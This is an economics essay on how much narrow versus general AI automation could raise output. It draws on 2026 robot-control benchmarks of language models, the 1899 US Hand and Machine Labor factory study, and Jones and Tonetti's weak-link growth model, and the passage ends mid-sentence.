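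So far this supports Erdil and Barnett, because breadth matters more than depth. But the speed-up of 1.44 in the first row of the table would still be very valuable, even though it is small next to a factor of 225. Total factor productivity in the economies Jones considers has grown by about 1.8% a year since the Industrial Revolution. A speed-up of 1.44 would raise this to 2.6%, and over 150 years productivity would rise about 47-fold instead of about 15-fold. A narrow system could therefore be among the most valuable inventions in history even if it fell far short of transforming research.

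That projection is generous because it assumes the faster rate lasts. Jones thinks the initial speed-up would be larger than the lasting one, because ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Progress in one industry also adds less to the whole economy if others lag behind.

### Cures and other unpriced gains

Erdil and Barnett measure value by output, which barely reflects some of the best results of research. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year despite treatment that costs $50,000 each, or $5 billion in all. A new drug cures them for $5,000 each, which cuts spending on the disease to $500 million and gives every patient ten more healthy years. If a healthy year is worth $100,000, a figure of the kind health economists use, the cure is also worth $100 billion a year to the patients, and most of that never appears in national output.

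By this standard, research could account for a far larger share of AI's benefits than 20% or 35%. Jones's framework allows for this because the outcome can be either years of life or productivity. Scientific discoveries with no commercial use are even harder to price.

Erdil and Barnett's claim about medicine survives this objection. They expect AI to speed up medical progress, too, mainly by automating work outside research, because scientists depend on so much of that work. A new drug needs factories, clinics and people to run trials. If those are the bottleneck, more AI chemists will just add to the drugs waiting to be tested and made. But the figures for output per hour do little to support this claim, which is about how medical progress works.

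### Specialised and general systems on the same task

The argument for general automation would be much weaker if specialised machines did each task better and more cheaply. Robotics allows unusually direct comparisons, because in 2026 researchers ran general language models and dedicated robot-control programs through the same tests. The dedicated programs, called policies, learn from recordings of robots at work and turn camera images into movements. They only control robots, but most can attempt many tasks.

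In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The model repeatedly looked at three camera views and chose where each hand should go next, with no training for the test and no help from a dedicated policy. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, compared with 19.3% for DM0.5, the best of the 40 policies on the public leaderboard.

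| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Coping with unfamiliar conditions | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Using memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences of actions | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

The specialist won three of the five categories, so the overall ranking depends on giving all five equal weight. Astra arranged objects to form the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, against under 5% for the best policy, but it built a tower in 2% of attempts, against 79% for the best policy. In one failed attempt, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. Astra also received a written description of each task, which the policies did not get. Being a general model did not guarantee success, since the older GPT-5.5 succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts with the same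 controls.

The question of cost favours the specialists. A dedicated policy runs quickly on a local computer once someone has paid to train it, whereas a language model charges for every look at the scene. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compares several arrangements on RoboDojo, using π0.5 as the dedicated policy. Its rule of thumb is that a million tokens cost about a dollar, which gives the last column here:

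| Arrangement | Success rate | Tokens per attempt | Token cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | None | None |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 million | $16 |
| π0.5 proposes movements and Astra reviews them four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 million | $11 |
| Astra alone, after studying recorded demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 million | $32 |
| Astra reviewing π0.5, after studying demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 million | $36 |

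The specialist succeeded nearly four times as often when the general model supervised it, and the combination cost less per success than the general model working alone. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) similarly found that, over 50 attempts, Astra used 45% fewer tokens when a policy assisted it than when it controlled the robot by itself.

The benefit of demonstrations is less clear. A single example lowered Astra's success rate from 22.9% to 17.9% in Zhang and colleagues' test, and in *VICTR* (2026) the model put a square on a peg in 20% of attempts with or without demonstrations. The larger gain in the table came from letting Astra study the benchmark's training data in advance and write its own notes and code. That data comes with the benchmark, but someone has to record it for a real robot.

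Simulation also makes slow systems look more capable in other ways. With ten times the usual number of steps, Astra completed 81.9% of RoboDojo because it could keep noticing and correcting its mistakes, but the attempts took more than three hours on average. On real robots, failed attempts can break things. Astra picked up and placed solid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own hardware trials after Astra's movements damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

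Two months later the newest general models were doing better. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs per task, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every attempt at the toy piano, the abacus and a task that involved fitting parts onto a moving cart. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine. No dedicated policy took the same test, so it doesn't show whether general models are ahead.

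By late November, language models held the top two places on a ranking that includes both kinds of model, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On the hardest tasks with real robots, the best one finished one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens. A person would be far cheaper. Playground calculates that if the pace since September lasted another year, the same model line would finish about nine in ten, in about three minutes and for $12 each. Extending a three-month trend for a year is risky, and at the slower pace of the previous two years the model line would finish only a quarter.

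Price also matters in offices. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that many tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2. They expect AI's effects to become more concentrated in a few fields, and their benchmark leaves out government and real estate in favour of areas such as chip design, biology, law and finance. More than half of its 11 fields are in research or engineering, the opposite of what Erdil and Barnett would choose. The selection is a judgment about where the best models will be worth their price, not where AI as a whole will be, since cheaper models can do much of the ordinary work.

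Some of the general models' advantage in controlling robots may come from specialised training. GPT-6.2 Astra controls robots much better than its programming skill would predict, and Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their general models specifically for robots. A company that adds this training to a general model can spread its cost over every customer who connects a robot, while a maker of dedicated robot policies has to recover the same cost from robot owners alone.

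## What nineteenth-century machines did, task by task

Each machine in a nineteenth-century factory was designed for a single task, such as trimming leather or driving nails. These factories are therefore a good test of how much narrow machines can achieve, and of how much depends on reorganising the work around them. The best evidence comes from a US government study that recorded how long each task took by hand and in a factory.

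### 626 products, each made in two ways

In 1894 Congress told the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to find out how machinery affected workers' output and the cost of production. His staff took five years and published the nearly 1,600-page *Hand and Machine Labor* in 1899. For each of 672 products, 626 of them manufactured goods, they found a producer who used traditional hand methods and one who used modern machines. They listed every task in order, with the time it took, the tools, any steam or water power, and the workers who did it. They defined each product narrowly, such as a circular saw blade with a given number of teeth, so that the two producers' goods were as similar as possible. Factories made much larger batches, so the staff scaled all the times to a standard quantity.

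Wright thought a summary of the results would be extremely valuable, but he had no way to calculate one. Economists made little use of the study until three economic historians digitised it. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, found that factories needed about a seventh of the labour time that hand producers did to make the same goods.

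The products are not a random sample, and the staff sought out the most modern factories and the most old-fashioned workshops. They found current hand producers for only about a quarter of the products. For the rest they relied on old records or on people who had once done the work, so the hand figures are on average almost three decades older than the factory figures. *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) compares the result with national statistics. A gap this large implies that manufacturing output per worker grew 1.8% a year throughout the century, while the paper's rough estimate of actual growth is 1.5%. The original study therefore probably exaggerates the average gain, but not wildly.

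A bigger limitation is that Wright's staff recorded only the labour spent directly on making each product and supervising that work. They collected no output prices or revenues, and no costs for machines, buildings or coal. The study therefore shows how many hours the factories saved, but not how profitable the machines were.

### A hundred pairs of shoes

One of the products was 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time and Labor Costs in Manufacturing 100 Pairs of Shoes, 1923* (1924) reprints the full table, which compares a shoemaker in 1863 with a factory in 1895:

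| | By hand, 1863 | In a factory, 1895 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | 72 | 173 |
| Tasks using steam power | 0 | 80 |
| Labour time for 100 pairs | 1,831 hours 40 minutes | 236 hours 6 minutes |
| Labour cost for 100 pairs | $458.19 | $59.55 |

The shoemaker needed more than 18 hours for each pair, and the factory less than two and a half. Average pay was about 25 cents an hour for both, so labour cost fell by almost exactly the same proportion as labour time. The saving of about $4 a pair had to cover the machines, the building and the coal before the factory was any better off.

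The shoemaker traced each customer's feet and carved a pair of lasts, the wooden forms on which he shaped the shoes. Carving took nearly 92 hours for 100 pairs. The factory bought lasts in standard sizes from a specialist supplier and used them for thousands of pairs. The comparison slightly overstates the factory's advantage because it leaves out the hours of the supplier's workers. If the shoemaker had also bought his lasts, the factory would have been 7.4 times as fast instead of 7.8. Shoes in standard sizes also didn't fit as well as shoes made for one customer's feet.

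Workers still did many tasks in the factory without power. They cut out the uppers with knives and patterns and sorted leather by eye. They used brushes to grease and rub the finished uppers on wooden forms, which took 13 of the 236 hours. Steam drove the machines that trimmed edges, nailed heels and polished. The factory also required work that no shoemaker had to do, such as stoking the boiler, repairing machinery and overseeing departments. In all, 371 people worked on the shoes.

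### What happened to each task

Wright's staff matched each hand task to the factory task that did the same work. Atack and colleagues used these matches to calculate how often factories kept, split, merged, dropped or added tasks, in 610 of the manufactured products:

| What the factory did | Share of hand tasks | Share of factory tasks | Factory tasks using steam or water power |
|---|---|---|---|
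| Kept the task as one task | 67% | 46% | 47% |
| Split one task into several | 13% | 15% | 62% |
| Merged several tasks into one | 11% | 4% | 81% |
| Rearranged several tasks into several others | 4% | 2% | 66% |
| Dropped the task | 4% | – | – |
| Added a new task | – | 33% | 37% |
| All tasks | 100% | 100% | 48% |

Most hand tasks therefore survived as recognisable single tasks, and fewer than half of those used power in the factory. For example, a shoemaker thinned leather with a hand knife where two pieces overlapped, and a factory worker did the same with a powered knife. Less often, factories combined tasks. A heavy sewing machine could attach the outer sole and lock the shank (the stiffener under the arch) in one operation, where the shoemaker had used two different awls.

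Merged tasks saved the most time in the 2022 analysis, taking 6.5% as long as the hand tasks they replaced, compared with 19% for tasks that stayed single. The difference nearly disappears when Atack and colleagues compare tasks within the same product. Factories merged tasks mostly in products where machines saved a lot of time on everything, so the merging itself may have contributed little, and the overall gap is weak evidence for redesigning work.

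A third of all factory tasks were new. About 15% of the new tasks were done by the engineers and firemen who ran the steam engines, and about 20% involved supervising, inspecting, finishing or packing. A shoemaker who makes the whole shoe knows whether he has done it properly, but when hundreds of people each do a small part, someone has to check the result.

New tasks took up 16% of factory labour time, whereas the dropped tasks had taken up only 3% of hand labour time. Atack and colleagues conclude that the change in tasks probably increased the demand for labour. But these percentages are shares of very different totals. If a product took 100 hours by hand and 14 in a factory, the dropped tasks had taken three hours and the new ones took a little over two. By this rough calculation, the new tasks added fewer hours than the dropped tasks had taken, and machines also saved hours on the remaining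 tasks. Manufacturing employment grew because Americans bought far more factory goods. Because each item took about a seventh of the labour, output had to rise more than sevenfold before these products employed more people.

### How much of the gain came from steam

To isolate the effect of power, Atack and colleagues took 4,257 tasks that stayed single and compared powered with unpowered ones within the same product. Their estimate has this form:

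ln(factory time / hand time) = product average − 1.13 × steam − 0.35 × water

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and "steam" is 1 if the factory used steam for the task and the hand producer did not. Since e^−1.13 is 0.32, a steam-powered task took about a third as long as it would have without steam, other things equal. Water power had a smaller effect (a task took about 70% as long), probably because rivers are seasonal.

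Powered and unpowered tasks may have differed in other ways, because factory owners chose which tasks to power. They had the most to gain from powering the tasks that were slowest by hand, and those tasks may have sped up a lot for other reasons. When Atack and colleagues also control for how long each task took by hand, the steam figure falls from 1.13 to 0.84, so part of the apparent effect of steam came from the choice of tasks. With this control, a powered task took about 43% as long as an unpowered one.

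In 2022 Atack and colleagues took another approach to the same problem. They gave a historian of technology a list of the verbs in the task descriptions, without the study itself, and asked which activities anyone could have mechanised by 1900. The historian included cutting, sewing, smoothing, stitching and conveying, but excluded making, overseeing, putting, finishing and marking because they depended on judgment or varied too much from case to case. Atack and colleagues then estimated the effect of power using only the differences that came from the historian's answers, not from factory owners' choices. By this method a powered task took 47% as long as an unpowered one, compared with 35% in the simpler estimate for the same tasks.

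The list also gives a rough idea of how much technically possible mechanisation did not happen. About 82% of the matched tasks involved an activity that machines could do somewhere in the world, but these modern factories used power for only 55%. That 55% includes a few tasks that the historian had judged machines unable to do, so nearly a third of all matched tasks could have been mechanised but had no power. This estimate is crude because it classifies tasks by verb, and "cutting" covers both stamping out soles and cutting soft leather around its flaws. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution about today's measures of exposure.

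Power explains between a quarter and a third of the factories' speed advantage over hand production. The 2022 estimates put the full advantage on matched tasks at nearly sixfold. The simpler method attributes a factor of about 1.8 to power and 3.3 to everything else, while the more cautious method attributes about 1.5 to power and 3.9 to everything else. By the simpler method, a typical unpowered factory task took about 30% as long as the same task by hand, and a typical powered one about 11%.

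The speed-up in unpowered tasks has a large effect on the total gain. Suppose a product took 100 hours by hand, 55 on tasks that the factory powered and 45 on tasks that it did not. At these rates, the factory would need 6 hours for the powered tasks and 14 for the others, a fivefold gain. If the unpowered tasks had stayed as slow as before, it would have needed 51 hours, only a twofold gain.

### Division of labour

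Unpowered tasks sped up partly because factories divided the work among many more people. The average worker in a hand workshop did 49% of the tasks that went into a product, compared with 9% in a factory. Economists since Adam Smith have argued that this saves time because firms can give each person the task they do best, nobody has to keep changing tools, and each person has less to learn. The Bureau of Labor Statistics made a similar point about shoemaking in 1924, when some factories had a different worker for each of 200 to 300 operations. It also described how leather for the uppers started at the top of the building and finished shoes left from the bottom.

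Atack and colleagues estimated how much several differences between workshops and factories contributed to the gain. The shares come from logarithms of the times, so the factors in the last column multiply to the total of about 5.5:

| Source of the gain | Share | Equivalent speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and water power | 35% | 1.8 times |
| Division of labour | 16% | 1.3 times |
| Production in large quantities | 2% | 1.04 times |
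| Age of the hand records | 10% | 1.2 times |
| Shorter working days and differences in quality | 3% | 1.05 times |
| Other differences between workshops and factories | 34% | 1.8 times |

The figure for division of labour is less reliable than the one for power. Atack and colleagues could compare powered and unpowered tasks within one factory, but they could measure division of labour only for a whole product. Products made by more specialised workers may have differed in other ways too, and the measured factors leave a third of the gain unexplained. Atack and colleagues do not claim that division of labour caused the 16% associated with it.

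The division of labour also required many customers. A shoemaker with one order a day could not keep 371 workers busy. Atack and colleagues think railways and other improvements in transport mattered because they let a factory sell to a much larger area. The typical factory batch was about 15 times as large as the typical hand batch. Specialisation was spreading well before steam power became common in American industry, so factories did not need powered machines to begin dividing up the work.

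Shoe factories kept saving time for decades. One factory needed about 143 hours to make 100 pairs of welted shoes in 1916, and a quarter less time in 1923. The Bureau credited better machines and better organisation, but did not try to separate their effects.

### Loss of skill

Critics at the time complained that machines turned craftsmen into servants. Atack, Margo and Rhode tested this in *De-skilling* by sorting 1,703 job titles from the study into office workers, skilled craftsmen, semi-skilled operatives and labourers. In about 36% of matched tasks, factories gave more of the work to operatives and labourers than hand producers did. Craftsmen's average share of the time spent on a task fell from 43% to 12%.

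Power explains only about 16% of this loss of skill. Craftsmen's share fell in unpowered tasks too, from 42% to 18%. When Atack and colleagues add measures of scale and the division of labour, the division of labour accounts for about 45% of the change, and the remaining effect of power is too small to distinguish from zero. An owner who had divided shoemaking into 173 tasks could hire someone without years of training to do just one of them, whether or not it used a machine.

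Job titles are an imperfect measure of skill. A worker at a leather-trimming machine needed skill and close attention to hold each shoe upside down against a fast blade that could ruin it in a moment. He could learn the job much faster than a whole trade, but his skill was worth less to employers who did not own that machine.

### The jobs behind the tasks

Wright's staff recorded tasks, not careers, so the study does not show what became of the hand shoemakers. The economic historian Hillary Vipond followed the same trade in England through the census, and Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) reproduces her summary. Between 1851 and 1911, 152,000 craft jobs in bootmaking disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. Few working bootmakers lost their jobs, and the craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it.

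The new jobs appeared in different places from the old ones. Vipond's thesis, *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, reports that craft jobs declined in every English county. Atlantic Fellows' *A shoemaker's tale* reports that the new, more specialised work was concentrated in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire, each of which gained more than 30,000 bootmakers. It also suggests that specialisation, rather than any particular machine, probably made the hand shoemakers obsolete, which agrees with the American findings on skill.

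Hand spinners fared much worse than shoemakers. In *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, Schneider estimates that up to 20% of British women and children spun yarn by about 1770, before machines eliminated the trade. According to Past & Present's *A historical episode of job destroying technology*, machines replaced hand spinners first in cotton, the easiest fibre to mechanise, and later in wool and flax. Spinning was nearly a single task, so a machine that could do it replaced nearly the whole job. Shoemaking involved dozens of tasks, and machines for many of them took decades to develop. This probably explains part of the difference between the two trades, though demand and the speed of adoption also mattered.

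New kinds of work have continued to appear since then. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, trace them to increases in demand at particular times and places, and find that they create new expertise that employers pay extra for. By contrast, much of the new work in nineteenth-century factories, such as firing a boiler or packing boxes, did not require a long apprenticeship.

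### How far the comparison with AI holds

The factories reached a sevenfold gain with machines that each did one task or a few, and more than half of their tasks used no power. This is good evidence that very large gains do not have to wait for machines that can do most work. It is weaker evidence for automating one task at a time, because Wright's staff compared workshops with complete factories and had no cases of a shoemaker who bought one machine and changed nothing else. Most of the gain came from sources other than power, including the division of labour, which favours the view that firms have to redesign the whole system. Factories later needed a second redesign to get the most out of electric motors.

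The steam engine was a general-purpose technology that drove narrow tools. One engine could power 80 tasks in a shoe factory, much as one language model can now serve many uses in a company. But the factory had to buy or build a machine for each task, so firms using general models may automate more of the tasks they could than these factories did.

Tasks done with powered machines still took around a tenth of the original labour time, because an operator had to hold the shoe against the blade. AI can sometimes finish a task with nobody present, which could save all the labour on that task unless someone has to check the work.

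The comparison with AI is weakest on the division of labour. As factories mechanised, jobs narrowed, and most factory workers did a single task. AI could broaden jobs instead, because a person who can hand several steps to one system may be able to take on a larger part of the work. Atack and colleagues suggest that AI could make it cheaper to reassign and reorganise tasks, and that workers may do better with a range of unrelated skills, as insurance, than with a single specialty. For much of the twentieth century, specialising was a good investment, since a factory skill was quick to learn and led to a fairly secure, well-paid job.

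If AI does broaden jobs, firms can't expect to repeat the gains that factories made by narrowing them. The closest historical equivalent to adding AI to existing tasks would then be adding power alone, which made factories 1.5 to 1.8 times as productive.

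## How much a few automated tasks can add to the whole economy

American factories of the 1890s made many goods in about a seventh of the labour time that hand producers needed, but the country did not become seven times richer. Shoes, for example, were a small part of what people bought, and much other work, such as teaching and nursing, had changed far less. Economists call an essential task a weak link if it limits total output however well people or machines do the other tasks.

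*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), is the fullest attempt to measure weak links. Charles Jones is a different economist from Benjamin Jones, who estimated how much AI could speed up research. Jones and Tonetti's model builds on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that treats AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation. Jones and Tonetti have revised their numbers several times, most recently on November 23, 2026. The figures below come from their March 2026 draft unless another date is given.

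### The production function

Jones and Tonetti treat total output as the result of many tasks:

Y = Z × [α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the output of each task. The α terms weight each task by its importance, and Z covers other influences on productivity, such as better product quality. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of one task makes total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite as long as the output of any one task is finite. Benjamin Jones's formula for research has the same form, and his typical θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5. At that value, if machines improve only one of two equally important tasks, total output can at most double, and a tenfold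 improvement in that task raises it by about 80%.

Each task has a simpler formula of its own:

Yᵢ = (ψₖ × machines) + (ψₗ × labour)

Here ψₖ and ψₗ (psi) are the productivity of machines and of people at that task. A machine can therefore replace a person completely within a task, but it can't make the other tasks unnecessary.

### Infinite productivity at some tasks

What would happen if machines became infinitely good at one group of tasks, and nothing else changed? If the group's cost share is *s*, the fraction of total spending that goes on it, output rises by the factor:

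(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

In a competitive economy, each group's share of the sum in the square brackets equals its share of spending. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term for a task shrinks to zero as its output goes to infinity. That leaves 1 − s of the original sum, and raising this to the exponent outside the brackets gives the factor above.

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which they put at about 2% of the American economy, and to all cognitive work. About two-thirds of national income goes to labour, and they assume that half of this, or a third of the economy, pays for work that someone could do remotely on a computer. The last column imagines that machines take over tasks with 95% of all costs. Each entry is output afterwards as a multiple of output before:

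| σ | Software (2%) | All cognitive work (33%) | Nearly everything (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.002 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

Infinitely productive software would add about 2% to output if σ is 0.5. Charles Jones used this example in the slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, with the rule that infinite output of a task raises GDP by the task's share of GDP. The rule holds only when σ is 0.5 and the share is small. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, software would add less than 1%. Infinitely productive cognitive work would add 19% if σ is 0.3 (they print 18%) and 50% if σ is 0.5, and it would more than triple output if σ is 0.75.

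American GDP is roughly $30 trillion a year, so even the 0.9% gain from software would be worth about $270 billion annually. The formula is consistent with a narrow tool being extremely profitable for its owner, but it gives reason to doubt that a few such tools could transform the economy.

It also suggests that a tool's quality doesn't matter very much. With σ at 0.3, doubling the productivity of all cognitive work would add 14% to output, three-quarters of the gain from making it infinite. A tenfold improvement would add 18.9%. As in research, covering more tasks matters more than improving each one further, though a set of decent narrow tools that covered the same tasks as a general system would do as well.

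In these calculations, Jones and Tonetti hold the output of the remaining tasks fixed, as if everyone whose work was automated stopped working. If the displaced office workers instead all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, labour on those tasks would double, and the same production function would give a gain of 48% instead of 19%. Benjamin Jones's figures for research are larger for the same reason, since he lets a laboratory spend the money it saves on other tasks. An accountant could not quickly become an electrician, so the 19% is more realistic for the first few years and the 48% for much later.

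The formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat an invention as a better way of doing an old task, so a GPS-guided tractor is a new procedure for tilling the soil. Unlimited software might lead to products that nobody can yet describe, and this calculation gives them no value. They also tried a version with new kinds of goods, which was much more complicated and led to many of the same predictions.

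Weak links also make failures more damaging. *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* (Neely, 2026) cites the economists' paper as finding that making tasks worth 1% of GDP ten times as productive raises output by less than 1%, whereas making them a tenth as productive immediately cuts output by 68%. The size of that loss depends heavily on σ: the production function gives 68% when σ is 0.2, 39% when it is 0.3 and 8% when it is 0.5. The calculation also assumes that nobody can go back to the old way of doing the work. In Neely's example, a weight-and-balance system failed at the airline Delta in November 2026 and delayed more than 1,000 flights, but crews did fall back on manual methods.

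### Evidence on σ

Nobody has directly measured σ for the whole economy. Economists have instead estimated how easily firms substitute between labour and capital. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies by Gechert and colleagues, which argues for an average of 0.3. They also cite newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 (Young) and 0.5 to 0.7 (Oberfield and Raval).

They treat these numbers as upper limits on σ, which measures substitution between tasks after firms have decided who or what does each one. The estimates also include changes in those decisions, since firms buy more machines when wages rise partly because they assign more tasks to machines. This is a good reason to choose a value at the low end, but it doesn't determine the exact value. If σ were as high as 0.7, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by 158%.

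Their other evidence is the share of national income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If σ were above 1, such a rapid increase in computing power should have raised the share. The fall suggests that σ is below 1 but gives little indication of how far below. Falling computer prices and the use of computers for more tasks push the share in opposite directions, and the share reflects only their net effect.

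Jones and Tonetti have apparently lowered their estimate from 0.3 to 0.2 since March, which nearly halves the gain from automating all cognitive work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that the version he read by July used 0.2, the value that also reproduces Neely's 68%.

### Why the switch itself adds nothing

Under the adoption rule, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine costs no more than the worker. Suppose a worker does a task for $50,000 a year, and a machine that used to cost more now costs the same. The firm may switch, but it saves nothing, and the economy produces the same output at the same cost. Jones and Tonetti prove that this is true in general when machines improve smoothly, so that firms automate each task just as the costs become equal. In that narrow sense, they find that automation adds nothing to growth.

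The gain comes later, as the machine gets cheaper. If its cost falls by 5% a year, it will cost about $30,000 after ten years, and the firm will save $20,000 a year on that task. A person doing the same task would probably have improved much more slowly, so automation moves work to machines that improve faster.

Jones and Tonetti compare this with measuring how much growth comes from new firms. Google added little to output in the year it started, so new firms account for almost no growth if economists count only each firm's first year, but for a great deal if they count everything firms like Google have done since. The contribution of automation similarly depends on how long economists keep counting the improvements.

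The result may fit AI less well than it fits older machinery. Language models can do some tasks for cents in fees that would cost dollars in wages, so the first firm to automate one saves money at once. The $1 million tool for Task A also had a large immediate gain, paying for itself in less than six months. Jones and Tonetti accept that sudden changes produce a jump in productivity, but their main calculation assumes no such changes occur.

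### Growth since 1950

To estimate how much automation has contributed in the past, Jones and Tonetti split the growth of total factor productivity into two parts:

Productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income × machines' lead)

The baseline is whatever would raise productivity on every task, such as people getting better at their work. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people at the tasks each does. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the numbers are:

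1.2% a year ≈ −0.1 + (0.35 × 3.6)

The paper calculates the baseline by subtraction. Its measure of labour's productivity grew by 2.3% a year, partly because workers concentrated on fewer tasks as machines took over the rest. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Dividing this by 1 − σ, or 0.7, gives a contribution of 2.4 percentage points, slightly more than the whole increase. Machines must therefore account for practically all the growth, which means they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

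Jones and Tonetti offer two reasons to believe the surprising finding that people got no better at their tasks in more than 70 years. They note that the official figures already remove the effect of better education, and they suspect that a graduate today would not be much better than one in 1950 at writing an essay without a computer.

The subtraction works only if firms, on average, first automate the tasks that use the most labour, which is an assumption of their method, not a finding. If the automated tasks had used less labour than average, automation would have freed fewer workers, and the baseline could be larger. They defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex calculation, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. The assumption also fits the nineteenth-century factories, whose owners seem to have favoured power for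 the tasks that were slowest by hand. Evidence from AI is more mixed, since people's use of Claude seems to depend heavily on which tasks are easy for it.

Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of the productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared. The machines would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, compared with an actual 42% in 2023. Further improvements would then hardly have mattered. The loss is 57% if σ is 0.1. If σ is 0.5, it is 134%, meaning that productivity would have shrunk.

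The results vary a lot between industries:

| Sector | Year automation stops | Share of productivity growth lost |
|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 20% |

The industry figures are lower partly because most of them start in 1987, which leaves less time for losses to build up. Computers lose the least because their baseline growth was so fast that most of the industry's progress would have happened without new automation.

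The thought experiment also assumes that inventors would have kept improving machines at the same rate. In reality, they would have had less reason to, because they could no longer sell machines for new tasks. The 87% is a useful measure of how much growth depended on automating new tasks, but no real policy could have produced that outcome.

### A chatbot as historian

The most doubtful input is the speed of automation. Official statistics do not record how many tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, which searches for sources and writes reports, to estimate it. For each sector, the tool listed essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed throughout the period, then estimated how far firms had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals. For private business, it estimated the automated share at 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000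 and 81% in 2023.

Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants instead of using ChatGPT, but decided that would take too long and that different people might judge tasks differently. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much ChatGPT's answers vary. The exercise could be improved, since the printed instructions for the motor industry ask ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms have automated each task. In their January draft, they called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

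Their check on this input is worrying. If the true rate of automation was half the chatbot's estimate, the machines' lead falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the baseline rises to 1.1 points, which is nearly all of the growth to be explained. They do not report how much growth would be lost in that case by stopping automation in 1950. Language models gave widely different answers when Yin and colleagues asked them to score exposure, so an error of this size is quite possible.

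The headline finding has also changed. The January draft found that stopping automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all productivity growth. Markus’ Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of the authors' February talk, attributes "around half" of past economic growth to automation, though this may refer to growth in total output, not just productivity. Other evidence, including the factory records, makes it plausible that automation mattered a great deal, but the 87% figure is much less secure than it looks.

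### Two simulated futures

For the future, Jones and Tonetti add the production of ideas. Automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and the new ideas make machines better, which leads to more automation. They call this a flywheel. They simulate it twice, first with machines improving at the rate seen across private business and then at the rate seen in the computer industry:

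| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above trend in 2060 | Infinite shortly before 2060 |

Income can't become infinite in a real economy, but in the model it marks the point at which growth accelerates without limit. The model reaches that point only if machines can eventually do every essential task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people become more productive, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

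In the slower simulation, economies have nearly the same income for about 75 years whether or not machines will eventually be able to do every task, because in each case plenty of tasks remain to be automated. In that case, general machine intelligence would matter enormously to people in the next century but have almost no effect on the growth that people working today will see. In the faster simulation, incomes diverge within a few decades.

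The eventual outcome depends on how strongly ideas lead to more ideas, which Jones and Tonetti summarise in one number, Φ (phi). If Φ is below 1, growth settles at:

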